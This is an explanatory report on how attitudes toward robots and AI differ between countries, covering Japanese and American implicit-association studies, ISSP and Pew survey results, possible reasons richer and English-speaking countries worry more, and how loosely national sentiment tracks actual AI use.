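MacDorman and colleagues worried that Japanese respondents might say they liked robots because Japan has a reputation for liking them, so they added an Implicit Association Test (IAT). The test measures how quickly someone links two ideas and doesn't ask for an opinion.

In the robot version, pictures of robots and humans appear on a screen, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words. The participant sorts them with two keys. In one round, robots share a key with pleasant words and humans share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings switch. Someone who associates humans with pleasant things will be faster when humans and pleasant words share a key. Researchers turn the difference into a score:

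*D = difference in average response time between the two rounds ÷ standard deviation of the response times*

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much a person's times vary, keeps people who are slow at everything from getting large scores. A score of zero means no preference.

MacDorman and colleagues tested 479 staff at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Because 95% of the Japanese participants were men, they compared the two countries separately for men and women. The Japanese men had far more experience of robots, through reading, films, exhibitions and physical contact. They also reported slightly warmer feelings towards robots, scoring 0.94 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 0.42 for the American men. But both groups preferred people to robots, and their average preference for humans on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) was the same, with an absolute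 D score of 0.40.

A second IAT paired robots and humans with pictures of weapons. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so more strongly. When asked directly, however, both groups said people were more threatening than robots, and the difference was again larger among the Americans. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that the higher rate of violent crime in the United States may explain the Americans' answer. They conclude that government policy, the structure of the economy and other factors may explain Japan's use of robots better than affection for robots does.

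*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) used both a questionnaire, the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), and the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in two online experiments with Japanese and Dutch participants. The Dutch were somewhat more negative on the questionnaire, but the overall difference was not statistically significant in either experiment, though it came close in one. On the IAT, both groups slightly preferred humans to robots, with average D scores of 0.26 and 0.27, and the difference between the countries was not significant.

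The two experiments also produced different questionnaire results. In one, the Dutch were more negative than the Japanese about robots with emotions. In the other, they were more negative about interacting with robots, and the average total scores were almost identical, at 36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch. A real cultural difference in attitudes to robot emotions should have appeared both times.

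Diana and colleagues recruited 669 people, but only 320 completed both tasks. The losses were heavier in Japan, where more than half of the recruits provided incomplete data. If people who were bored by robots gave up early, the remaining sample would make Japan look keener on robots than it is. Dutch participants whose questionnaire answers were less favorable to robots also showed a stronger preference for humans on the Implicit Association Test. Japanese participants showed no such link, so the two tests may not measure the same thing in both countries.

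Neither test directly measures a person's real opinion. MacDorman and colleagues explain that someone may associate robots with weapons because of films without believing that robots are dangerous. IAT scores are still evidence, and in these studies they give little support to the idea that the Japanese are especially fond of robots.

Diana and colleagues also cite a comparison in which Japanese participants accepted and trusted robots less than German participants did. The study was small, with 36 Japanese and 66 German participants, who judged photographs of household robots online. The two groups were similarly anxious about the robots.

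### Evidence that supports the stereotype

Newer experiments on AI support the stereotype more than older ones on robots do. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people in Japan and the United States play games in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit the partner's goodwill. Americans exploited AI partners more than human ones, while the Japanese treated both about equally. Dunigan Folk and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese adults expected to enjoy a conversation with a social chatbot more than Americans did. These experiments test something that the robot questionnaires mostly leave out, although cooperating with an AI in a game is different from wanting one in a hospital.

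The strongest evidence that East Asians are more accepting comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes around the world ask people the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries and found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. The ISSP surveys the adult population, so it avoids the main weakness of studies that rely on students, university staff or fans of a robot dog.

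In the ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023), respondents rated how comfortable they would be with riding in a driverless car and with a robot operating on them, from 0 ("totally uncomfortable") to 10 ("totally comfortable"). Bautista and colleagues counted answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. By that standard, 57% of respondents across 29 countries were uncomfortable with driverless cars and about half were uncomfortable with robotic surgery.

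Counting only low scores may make people in Japan and South Korea look more comfortable than they are. Survey researchers have often found that East Asians choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do. Someone who answers 5 out of habit would not count as uncomfortable, even if they felt no better about the car than an American who answered 3. This probably doesn't account for the whole difference, but comparing the shares who gave scores of 7 or more would help check.

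The ISSP results do not divide simply between East and West. Respondents in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions that Bautista and colleagues analysed, including one about jobs. China was not among the 29 countries, so the results cannot show whether attitudes there resemble those in Japan, the Philippines or neither.

Even in Japan, comfort with AI in cars and surgery does not extend to everything AI does. *How People Deal with the Advancement of Digitalization* (Kobayashi and Murata, 2025) reports that nearly 60% of respondents in the Japanese part of the ISSP agreed that AI has many benefits for human life. They chose disaster prevention most often as an area where they expected AI to be useful. But about 70% were uncomfortable with being unable to check whether information from AI was accurate.

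Nearly half of Japanese respondents were also worried about AI taking human jobs, compared with an average of about 60% across the 29 countries and 68% in the US. Even so, this contradicts MacDorman and colleagues' claim that people in Japan have never seen automation as a threat to jobs, which they based on Japanese companies' habit of retraining workers instead of dismissing them.

### How much depends on the country

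Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in answers to these questions. The rest was among people in the same country. This does not mean that countries hardly differ.

The calculation uses a logistic model, a standard method for questions with two possible outcomes, such as worried or not worried. In the model, each person has an underlying level of worry and counts as worried if it passes a threshold. The model measures worry in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60% of people are worried, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are about 0.41.

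On this scale, the variance among individuals in the same country is fixed by convention at about 3.29. A between-country share of 6% then gives the variance between countries:

*variance between countries = 0.06 ÷ 0.94 × 3.29 ≈ 0.21*

The standard deviation between countries is the square root of 0.21, or about 0.46. If countries follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations (0.90) of the average, which gives log-odds from about −0.49 to 1.31. In most countries, then, between 38% and 79% of people would be worried.

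The actual results for the jobs question are close to this. Finland was near the bottom, with about 43% worried, and the Philippines near the top, with about 82%. A politician would face very different electorates in those two countries, even though differences between countries account for a tiny share of the overall variation.

However, nationality is a weak predictor of whether an individual is worried. If 70% of people are worried in one country and 49% in another (about one standard deviation above and below the average), two people picked at random, one from each country, will give the same answer about half the time. In about 36% of pairs, only the person from the more worried country will be worried, and in about 15%, only the person from the less worried country will be.

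Knowing a respondent's country barely helps predict whether they are worried. Someone who guessed that every respondent was worried would be right about 60% of the time. Guessing the majority answer in each respondent's country would raise that to only about 62%, because in most countries the majority is worried.

The 5% to 7% share is approximate. Some of the variation within countries comes from people who misread a question or would answer differently next week, so real disagreement within a country is smaller than it looks. Variation between countries also has sources other than culture. The surveys took place between late 2022 and early 2026, while ChatGPT was making AI far more familiar, so two countries surveyed three years apart could differ because of timing alone. Some countries also used interviewers, while others used written forms.

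### How China, South Korea and Japan differ

People who discuss East Asian attitudes usually have Japan in mind, but attitudes in neighbouring countries often differ. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, South Korea had the smallest share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, at 16%. Japan has a gloomier reputation. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* calls Japanese public opinion "strikingly pessimistic", based on the Ipsos data in Stanford's 2025 AI Index.

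China is at the other extreme of the same index, with about 83% of respondents saying that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese figure probably overstates national enthusiasm, because it comes from an online survey. But in a survey of 7,896 people in eight countries, including Japan and the United States, people in China were also the most willing to use partly automated driving, and the British were the least willing.

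The Japanese also say they know less about AI. In Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), only 4% of Japanese respondents said they knew a lot about AI tools, the lowest share of the 21 countries, and 21% said they knew nothing at all. The figures for South Korea were 14% and 7%. Modesty may explain part of this, since people in different countries may mean different things by "a lot". But the Japanese had also used AI less, at least a few years ago. The *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that 9.1% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, a lower share than in China, the United States, Germany or Britain.

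Japanese people can be pessimistic about AI and still report relative comfort in the ISSP survey. Someone may expect little from AI in general and rarely use it, but not object to a driverless bus that would take her to the doctor.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrow version of the stereotype. Japanese and South Korean adults are, on average, more comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery than people in most of the other countries surveyed, and Chinese people who answer online surveys are unusually positive about AI as a whole. There is no good evidence that people in all three countries share a fondness for machines that Westerners lack. A company planning driverless taxis might reasonably expect fewer uncomfortable passengers in Osaka than in Manila, but it would still need to survey people in Osaka.

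## Why are people in richer countries more worried?

People in high-income countries tend to worry more about AI than people in middle-income countries. Part of the gap probably comes from how pollsters word their questions and whom they reach. Several explanations for the rest fit some countries well but not others, and the evidence for all of them is correlational.

### The pattern and its exceptions

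Pew's 2026 survey covered more than 50,000 people in high- and middle-income countries, and Lippert found concerns about AI "especially widespread" in the high-income group. Southern reports that people in richer countries were more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. According to АПН, 76% of people in Australia and South Korea expected this, compared with 71% of Americans, 61% of Britons and Canadians, and 26% of Nigerians. People in richer countries were also generally more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, as about 54% of South Koreans and 52% of Australians did. Pakistan had the largest share who expected AI to narrow the gap, at 24%.

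Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, used the Ipsos results in Stanford's 2025 AI Index to compare attitudes toward AI with GDP per head, adjusted for local prices. In every country with a GDP per head below $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries were rich, such as the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway. Singapore, which is wealthy but strongly optimistic, is the clearest exception.

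South Korea fits the pattern of greater worry in richer countries on some questions but not others. In Pew's 2025 survey, South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Yet South Koreans are among the most likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs and increase inequality. Worry may therefore rise with income for different reasons on different questions.

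People in some poorer countries are also very worried. In Pew's 2026 survey, Brazilians were as worried as Americans. In the ISSP data that Bautista and colleagues analysed, people in the Philippines worried far more about jobs than people in much richer Finland.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup called its own version of the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". "West" may be a better word than "rich", because Singapore, South Korea and Israel are rich countries outside Western Europe and the English-speaking world. Because there are so few rich countries outside the West, surveys can't easily separate the effect of wealth from that of other things Western countries share.

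### Economic hopes and threatened jobs

People in poorer countries may have more to gain from AI. A chatbot that can recognise malaria helps a village without a doctor, but in a city full of doctors it may look like a threat to their jobs. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, described by Economics Observatory, found that workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects. The study suggests that one reason is this kind of leapfrogging, where AI provides a service people previously lacked. That explanation is hard to test, and other causes could produce the same correlation.

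Recent growth might matter more than income. Singapore and South Korea became rich within living memory, so many of their older people have seen new technology arrive as wages rose. Greece and Italy, where about half of adults were mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey, have stagnated for long periods. But Spain also had a deep slump after 2008, and Spaniards are among the most positive in Western Europe. Americans are very worried despite decades of faster growth than most rich countries. The explanation is only a hypothesis, because anyone can find a pattern like this in a handful of countries after seeing the results.

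Rich countries also have more office jobs, which chatbots threaten more directly than farm work or construction. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's 15-country poll, fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially strong in advanced economies, where people were generally the most pessimistic. The Philippines might fit this explanation too, because it has a large call-centre industry, but that can't explain why Filipinos were also the most uncomfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

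Within countries, people with office jobs seem to be less worried about AI than other people, which is evidence against the idea that the threat to those jobs causes the worry. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education, who are less likely to work in offices, were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. YouGov found that only 16% to 27% of workers in nine Western countries were worried about AI's effect on their current job, although the most common view in all nine was that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. Fear for the economy or for other people's jobs could still account for some of the gap between countries.

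### Hearing more about AI

People in rich countries have heard more about AI, including about its dangers. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about it, while the lowest national figures were 12% and 14%, according to Futurism. Pew's Moira Fagan said that greater awareness goes with a stronger belief that AI will eliminate jobs, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

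This explanation works less well for general concern. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned, and these people presumably see less news about AI. Awareness also doesn't explain the differences between rich countries. Americans and Canadians are more worried than people in Germany, Japan and Singapore, but in 2026 only 48% of Americans and 47% of Canadians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with more than half of people in the other three countries.

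The tone of media coverage could matter more than its amount. People in a country where newspapers cover AI mainly through layoffs and lawsuits may become more worried than people in one where newspapers cover it through medical discoveries. To test this, researchers would have to score the tone of coverage in many countries and compare it with later changes in opinion. They can't use Pew's question for this, because someone who has heard a lot about AI may have heard mostly praise.

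### Democracy and trust in government

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) propose a political explanation in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*. People whose governments rarely explain decisions may get used to this, and so mind less when a computer's decisions can't be explained either. For example, someone who has repeatedly been refused a building permit without a reason may not find it strange when an algorithm does the same.

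Kiss and Rosa-García compared national averages from the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. On average, people in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI, trusted it less and thought it less trustworthy. The table shows the "premium" for emerging economies, which is how many points higher their average scores were than those of advanced economies, before and after statistical adjustments.

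| Outcome | No adjustment | Adjusted for democracy | Adjusted for democracy and other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Trust | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Adjusting for democracy alone shrinks the premium by 35% to 45%. Most of the premium disappears in the last column, which also adjusts for age, sex, education, GDP per head and how much people say they know about AI. But with 12 variables and only 47 countries, those results could easily change if a few countries were swapped for others.

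The link with democracy survives some serious checks. It became slightly stronger when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so a few authoritarian countries don't account for it. Results were similar with democracy scores from 2017, so recent AI is unlikely to have created the correlation by weakening democracy.

Its main weakness is that nobody asked the respondents whether they mind unexplained decisions. Democracies also tend to have a freer press, which can report AI's failures. That reporting would produce the same correlation even if nobody had become used to opaque government. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their results are correlations between countries and don't establish a cause.

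Trust in government may also make people less worried, since someone who expects the state to control a technology has less reason to fear it. Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* reports that many adults in India, Indonesia and Israel trust their own government to regulate AI. Relatively few people in India and Israel were also mainly concerned about AI. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which people in flawed democracies trusted government more and had more positive attitudes to AI than people in full democracies. But the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI solutions specifically.

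People's trust in a government to regulate AI may reflect their opinion of that government more than their opinion of AI. Across seven middle-income countries in Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. Fagan connected this to increasingly favourable views of China in many middle-income countries.

### Age

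Richer countries have older populations, and in most countries older people are more worried about having more AI in daily life, but age probably explains only a small part of the difference between countries. In Britain, 46% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned in 2025, compared with 31% of those under 35, a gap of 15 points. Suppose half of the adults in a rich country are 50 or over, compared with a quarter in a poorer one, and the poorer country has correspondingly more adults under 35. If both countries had Britain's age gap, the older population would raise the share who are mainly concerned by only about four points (a quarter of 15), whereas the difference between Britain and India was 20 points.

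Based on age alone, people in poorer countries should often be more worried about jobs than people in richer ones, because poorer countries have younger populations and younger adults often fear job losses more. The News International reports that younger adults were more afraid of job losses than older ones in rich countries such as Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden, and also in Indonesia, India and Malaysia. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that people aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses.

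### Why English-speaking countries are more negative

Income also can't explain a large difference among Western countries. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five in Western Europe (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Only 25% to 28% of people in the English-speaking countries expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Spaniards (49%) and Danes (42%) were the most optimistic, although Spain is the poorest of the five European countries and Denmark is the richest.

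The difference was widest on jobs and culture. YouGov subtracted the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect from the share who thought it was having a positive one. For job security, the net score was −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. For creative culture, it was −25 in Britain and +30 in Spain.

Job protection might be part of the reason, because permanent employees are harder to dismiss in Italy and Spain than in Britain or the United States. In the English-speaking countries, 33% to 36% were worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 21% to 28% in the other countries. But the countries did not divide this way over current jobs, where job protection should matter most. Dismissal is also fairly easy in Denmark, but unemployed people there get generous support, so a broader safety net may matter more than protection against dismissal.

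The four countries also share films, newspapers and social media, so a frightening story in one can quickly reach the others. But shared English-language media probably don't explain the worry on their own, since Singapore's main working language is English and its people are optimistic.

Translation could also explain the cluster. People in the four countries answer the questions in English, while everyone else answers a translation. If a question sounds slightly harsher in English, all four countries will look more negative. The cluster is also less clear in Pew's 2025 survey, where the five most worried countries were the United States, Australia, Italy, Greece and Brazil.

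### How surveys can create the pattern

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence and have often found more of it in poorer countries. It would make people there look more enthusiastic in surveys that ask whether they agree with positive statements about AI. The perceived trustworthiness scale that Kiss and Rosa-García used consists of positive expectations, so a habit of agreeing would look like confidence in AI.

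Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, which allows a rough check for people who agree out of habit, since they will say yes to both. The table shows the results by region, in per cent.

| Region | Excited | Nervous | Average of the two | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64 | 52 | 58 | +12 |
| Latin America | 56 | 47 | 51.5 | +9 |
| North America | 29 | 65 | 47 | −36 |
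| Europe | 39 | 50 | 44.5 | −11 |

People in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America said yes more often overall, as agreement bias predicts. If the habit adds the same number of points to both answers, it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

*(excited + habit) − (nervous + habit) = excited − nervous*

The last column still shows a large difference between regions, so agreement bias can't explain everything, but it could explain a lot. Excitement was 25 points higher in the Asia-Pacific region than in Europe, and the average of the two answers was 13.5 points higher. If agreement bias caused that whole difference in averages, it would account for about half of the gap in excitement. By the same calculation, it would account for 11 points of the 35-point gap in excitement between Asia-Pacific and North America. These are rough upper limits, because some people really do feel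 both excited and nervous. The regions also mix richer and poorer countries. Asia-Pacific, for example, includes Japan.

Online samples add to the problem because they probably exaggerate enthusiasm in poorer countries, and some studies narrow their samples further. In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) analysed only people who had used AI technologies. Their South African participants were 37 years old on average, and their Irish participants were 52. They avoided part of the difficulty by analysing each country separately, but anyone who compared average trust in the two countries would also be comparing people of different ages.

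Pew's face-to-face interviews and its choice between excitement and concern reduce both problems, but missing answers can still create a gap between richer and poorer countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 35% of people in four high-income countries (the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel) were mainly concerned, compared with 31% in four middle-income ones (Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and India). Among people who gave an answer, the averages were 36% and 35%. These eight countries can't represent the whole survey, but the income pattern may be much weaker for general concern than for jobs.

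### How much is left for culture

Culture, in the sense of values that people pass down over generations, probably explains only a small part of the income pattern. Kiss and Rosa-García tested one measure of it in 42 countries, an index of individualism (how much a country values personal independence over loyalty to the group). When they adjusted only for democracy, acceptance of AI was 0.42 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in individualism. When they also adjusted for wealth, education, AI knowledge and other differences, the link with acceptance was close to zero, though a weaker link of 0.21 with perceived trustworthiness remained.

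Those adjustments may remove some of culture's real influence, because values can affect how a country governs and educates its people. But even if culture caused a third of the 5% to 7% of variation that lies between countries in the ISSP data, it would account for only about 2% of the differences in people's opinions. Long-standing values also can't explain sudden changes, such as the 14-point jump in American concern that Pew Research Center recorded between 2022 and 2023. That jump is larger than the 11-point gap between the United States and Britain in 2025.

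Better surveys could separate the explanations. To measure agreement bias, pollsters could ask a random half of each country's respondents whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and the other half whether it has more drawbacks than benefits. To test the political explanation, they could ask people how much they mind unexplained decisions. Comparing people in the same occupation, such as accountants in Lagos and London, would help show whether threatened jobs matter more than nationality.

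Studying migrants and bilingual people could help show how much culture and language contribute to the difference in worry between countries. If Nigerians who move to Britain become as worried as their British neighbours within a few years, their new surroundings probably matter more than the values they grew up with. In Canada, French and English speakers share a national government but largely follow different media. If French speakers were less worried, pollsters could give bilingual Canadians the questionnaire in a randomly chosen language to find out how much of the difference came from the translation.

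## Do countries that like AI more use it more?

How much a country likes AI is only loosely related to how much it uses it. People in rich countries use AI more than people in poorer ones, although they tend to worry about it more. Within a country, daily users are usually less worried than everyone else, but the difference is modest, and nobody knows whether using AI reduces worry or worry reduces use.

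### Gallup's survey of 37 countries

Gallup also asked people how often they used AI in its September 2026 survey, which found that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Gallup ran the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products. According to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July. The results so far leave out India, Australia and Malaysia.

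Gallup first tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants objected to choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". One woman in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion. It asked these questions only of people who had heard of AI.

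*Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the median country, 81% of adults had heard of AI tools and 43% had used them at least once. In Singapore, 79% had used them and 46% used them daily. In Malawi, 3% had used them and 1% used them daily. Any feelings about AI that Gallup recorded in Malawi come only from the 12% of adults who had heard of it, and they probably had more schooling and better internet access than most.

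Gault gives 43% as the median share of *daily* users, but that can't be right. By Antipov's figures, daily use averaged 29% in seven rich Western countries and 17% in the other 30, or about 19% overall. If the median were 43%, at least 19 of the 37 countries would have to reach that level, and the overall average would be at least 22% even if nobody in the other countries used AI daily.

In the median country, 72% of people who knew about AI felt at least one positive emotion about it and 41% felt at least one negative one. Curiosity was the most common emotion, and counting it as positive probably makes people look more enthusiastic than they are, since people can be curious about something they dread. People were also more hopeful for themselves than for their countries. Chalfant reports that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18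 expected it to benefit their country.

According to Gault, positive feelings were generally more common where more people used AI. The United States was an exception. Negative feelings outnumbered positive ones there, as they did in Egypt and Palestine. Worry was highest in the United States (74%), followed by the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Daily use in countries like these was well above the average for other countries.

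### Are frequent users less worried?

People who use AI more often trust it more. Antipov reports that in the United States, 45% of daily users had a lot of trust in the accuracy of AI's answers, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of less frequent users and 8% of people who had never used it.

Worry follows a less regular pattern. Among Americans, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI. In Canada, the figures were 54%, 72% and 69%. In both countries, less frequent users were slightly more worried than people who had never used AI, which suggests that trying AI is not enough to calm people down.

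These figures also allow an estimate of how much less likely worried people are to use AI every day. Among Americans who know about AI, 74% are worried and 26% are not. Among daily users, the split is 68% to 32%. So:

*daily use among the worried ÷ daily use among the rest = (68 ÷ 74) ÷ (32 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.75*

Americans who are worried about AI are about three-quarters as likely as other Americans to use it every day. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for Canada, where 64% are worried. If worry caused the whole difference in Canada, eliminating it would raise daily use from 29% to about 37%, still well below Singapore's 46%. The real effect could be smaller, because using AI every day may make people less worried. It could be larger if, for example, Canadians with office jobs both use AI more and worry about it more.

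Gallup senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that "the biggest unanswered question is causality". Experience with AI may make people comfortable with it, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it.

An Ipsos survey for Google found a much wider gap. Among people who used AI a lot, 86% were excited and 14% were concerned, compared with 29% and 71% among people who didn't use it. The two answers add up to 100% in each group, so the survey probably offered no middle answer, which would exaggerate the gap. Google also has an interest in showing that people who try AI like it.

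### What usage data add

Surveys depend on what people remember and on what they count as AI. Microsoft instead estimates use from data that Windows computers send back to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the estimate works. It begins with the share of Microsoft users who visit services such as ChatGPT, then adjusts for people who have no computer and people who use AI on their phones:

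*AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor*

By this measure, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026).

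Misra and colleagues found that AI use closely follows GDP per head. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean that richer countries always used AI more. Part of this comes from the formula for AI use, which multiplies by computer ownership, and rich countries have more computers. But lack of access does keep people from using AI, whatever they think of it.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) shows how much internet access could matter. In early 2026, 27.5% of people in the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, so the North's rate was 79% higher. But 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Among people with access, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South use AI, and the North's rate is 30% higher. Among people with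 basic digital skills, the North's rate is 23% higher.

Attitudes can't explain the North's lead in AI use, since people there trust AI less. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that, in the study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

Among countries of similar wealth, attitudes might matter more. The table shows Gallup's worry figures and Microsoft's estimates of AI use in early 2026, both in per cent, for the six most worried countries.

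| Country | Worried about AI | Use AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 74 | 31.3 |
| Netherlands | 67 | 42.1 |
| Canada | 64 | 37.3 |
| United Kingdom | 63 | 42.2 |
| New Zealand | 61 | 43.0 |
| Ireland | 60 | 48.4 |

AI use in all six countries was far above the world figure of 17.8%, but the most worried of them used it least and the least worried used it most. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, especially when they are the six most worried. Still, Misra and colleagues also found that Americans used AI less than their country's wealth would predict, and they name public sentiment as a possible reason, along with education, regulation and workplace adoption.

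Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026) goes further, claiming that the countries leading in AI adoption are increasingly those whose people see it as an opportunity. Singapore fits this pattern, but Norway and Thailand do not. Norway ranked third in the world for AI use in early 2026, although Norwegians are among the most cautious about AI in the Ipsos data. Microsoft notes strongly positive sentiment in Thailand, but only 13.4% of working-age Thais used AI in the second quarter, according to RYT9.

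Microsoft's estimates are also rough. Misra and colleagues blend a country's figure with the world average when unusually few of its users agree to share their data, as in parts of Europe. This lowers the estimate for countries with heavy use, which may be why Microsoft put use in Denmark at 28.7% in late 2025, while an official survey that year found 48.4%.

For China, the measures disagree even more. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's 2025 estimate as 15.4%, yet Gallup found a year later that 35% of people in China used AI *every day*. Misra and colleagues warn that their Chinese data are incomplete, so the Microsoft figure is probably much too low. Differences of a few points between countries, such as those in the table, therefore deserve little weight.

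### Denmark and Romania

Denmark has the highest use of generative AI in the European Union, and Romania has the lowest. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) examined whether trust explains the difference. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. But the Melbourne and KPMG study found that Romanians trusted AI slightly more, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for Danes.

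Skills and opportunities fit the difference in use better than attitudes do. In a European survey, 89% of Danes but only 56% of Romanians considered themselves skilled enough to use recent digital technologies in daily life. Romanians were also furthest behind in using AI at work and in formal education, where a boss or teacher might introduce people to it. Romania's rate of use was 19% of Denmark's in both settings (for work, 5.2% of Romanians against 27.2% of Danes), compared with 43% for private use.

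The difference between the countries was much smaller among educated people. Among highly educated adults aged 25 to 54, 44.7% of Romanians and 66.7% of Danes had used generative AI. Among those with little education, 3.4% of Romanians and 31.6% of Danes had.

The finding about trust is weaker than it looks, because the mismatch between trust and use appears only when trust from the Melbourne and KPMG study's online panels is compared with use from Eurostat's more representative survey. Within the panels, Romanians and Danes were similar in both trust and use, with 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes using AI at least every few months. The Romanian respondents were also more likely to have degrees (56%) than the Danish ones (45%).

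Attitudes and use do go together on another question, which measures whether people like AI more closely than a question about trust does. In a 2024 European survey, 86% of Danes had a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 55% of Romanians. Danes may use AI more partly because they like it, or their better digital skills may lead them to both like and use it. Lucau and colleagues therefore conclude only that skills and opportunities fit the difference in use better than trust does, and that their data can't separate the causes.

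### Robots and chatbots in Japan

Industrial robots offer another test, and they have been widely used for longer than AI. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, measures robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In 2023, it was 1,012 in South Korea, 770 in Singapore, 470 in China, 429 in Germany, 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States, against a world average of 162. Germany had slightly more robots per manufacturing worker than Japan, although the Germans whom Bartneck and colleagues surveyed were less comfortable interacting with robots than the Japanese.

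In *Demographics and Automation*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give an explanation for robot density that doesn't involve attitudes. They argue that ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Employers then have to pay these workers more, so replacing one with a machine saves more money. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots, and ageing alone accounted for more than a third of the differences in adoption between countries.

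To test whether robot adoption was influencing ageing, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later robots can't have affected. Predicted ageing was still linked to robot adoption, and the link was stronger in industries that depended more on middle-aged workers. A general national fondness for robots wouldn't explain that difference, because it should affect all industries alike.

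Ageing still doesn't explain most of the differences. Some come from what a country makes, since car and electronics factories use far more robots than clothing factories. Attitudes could explain some of the rest, but the attitudes of employers and factory workers probably matter more than the public's, because the public has no say in whether a car plant buys a welding robot.

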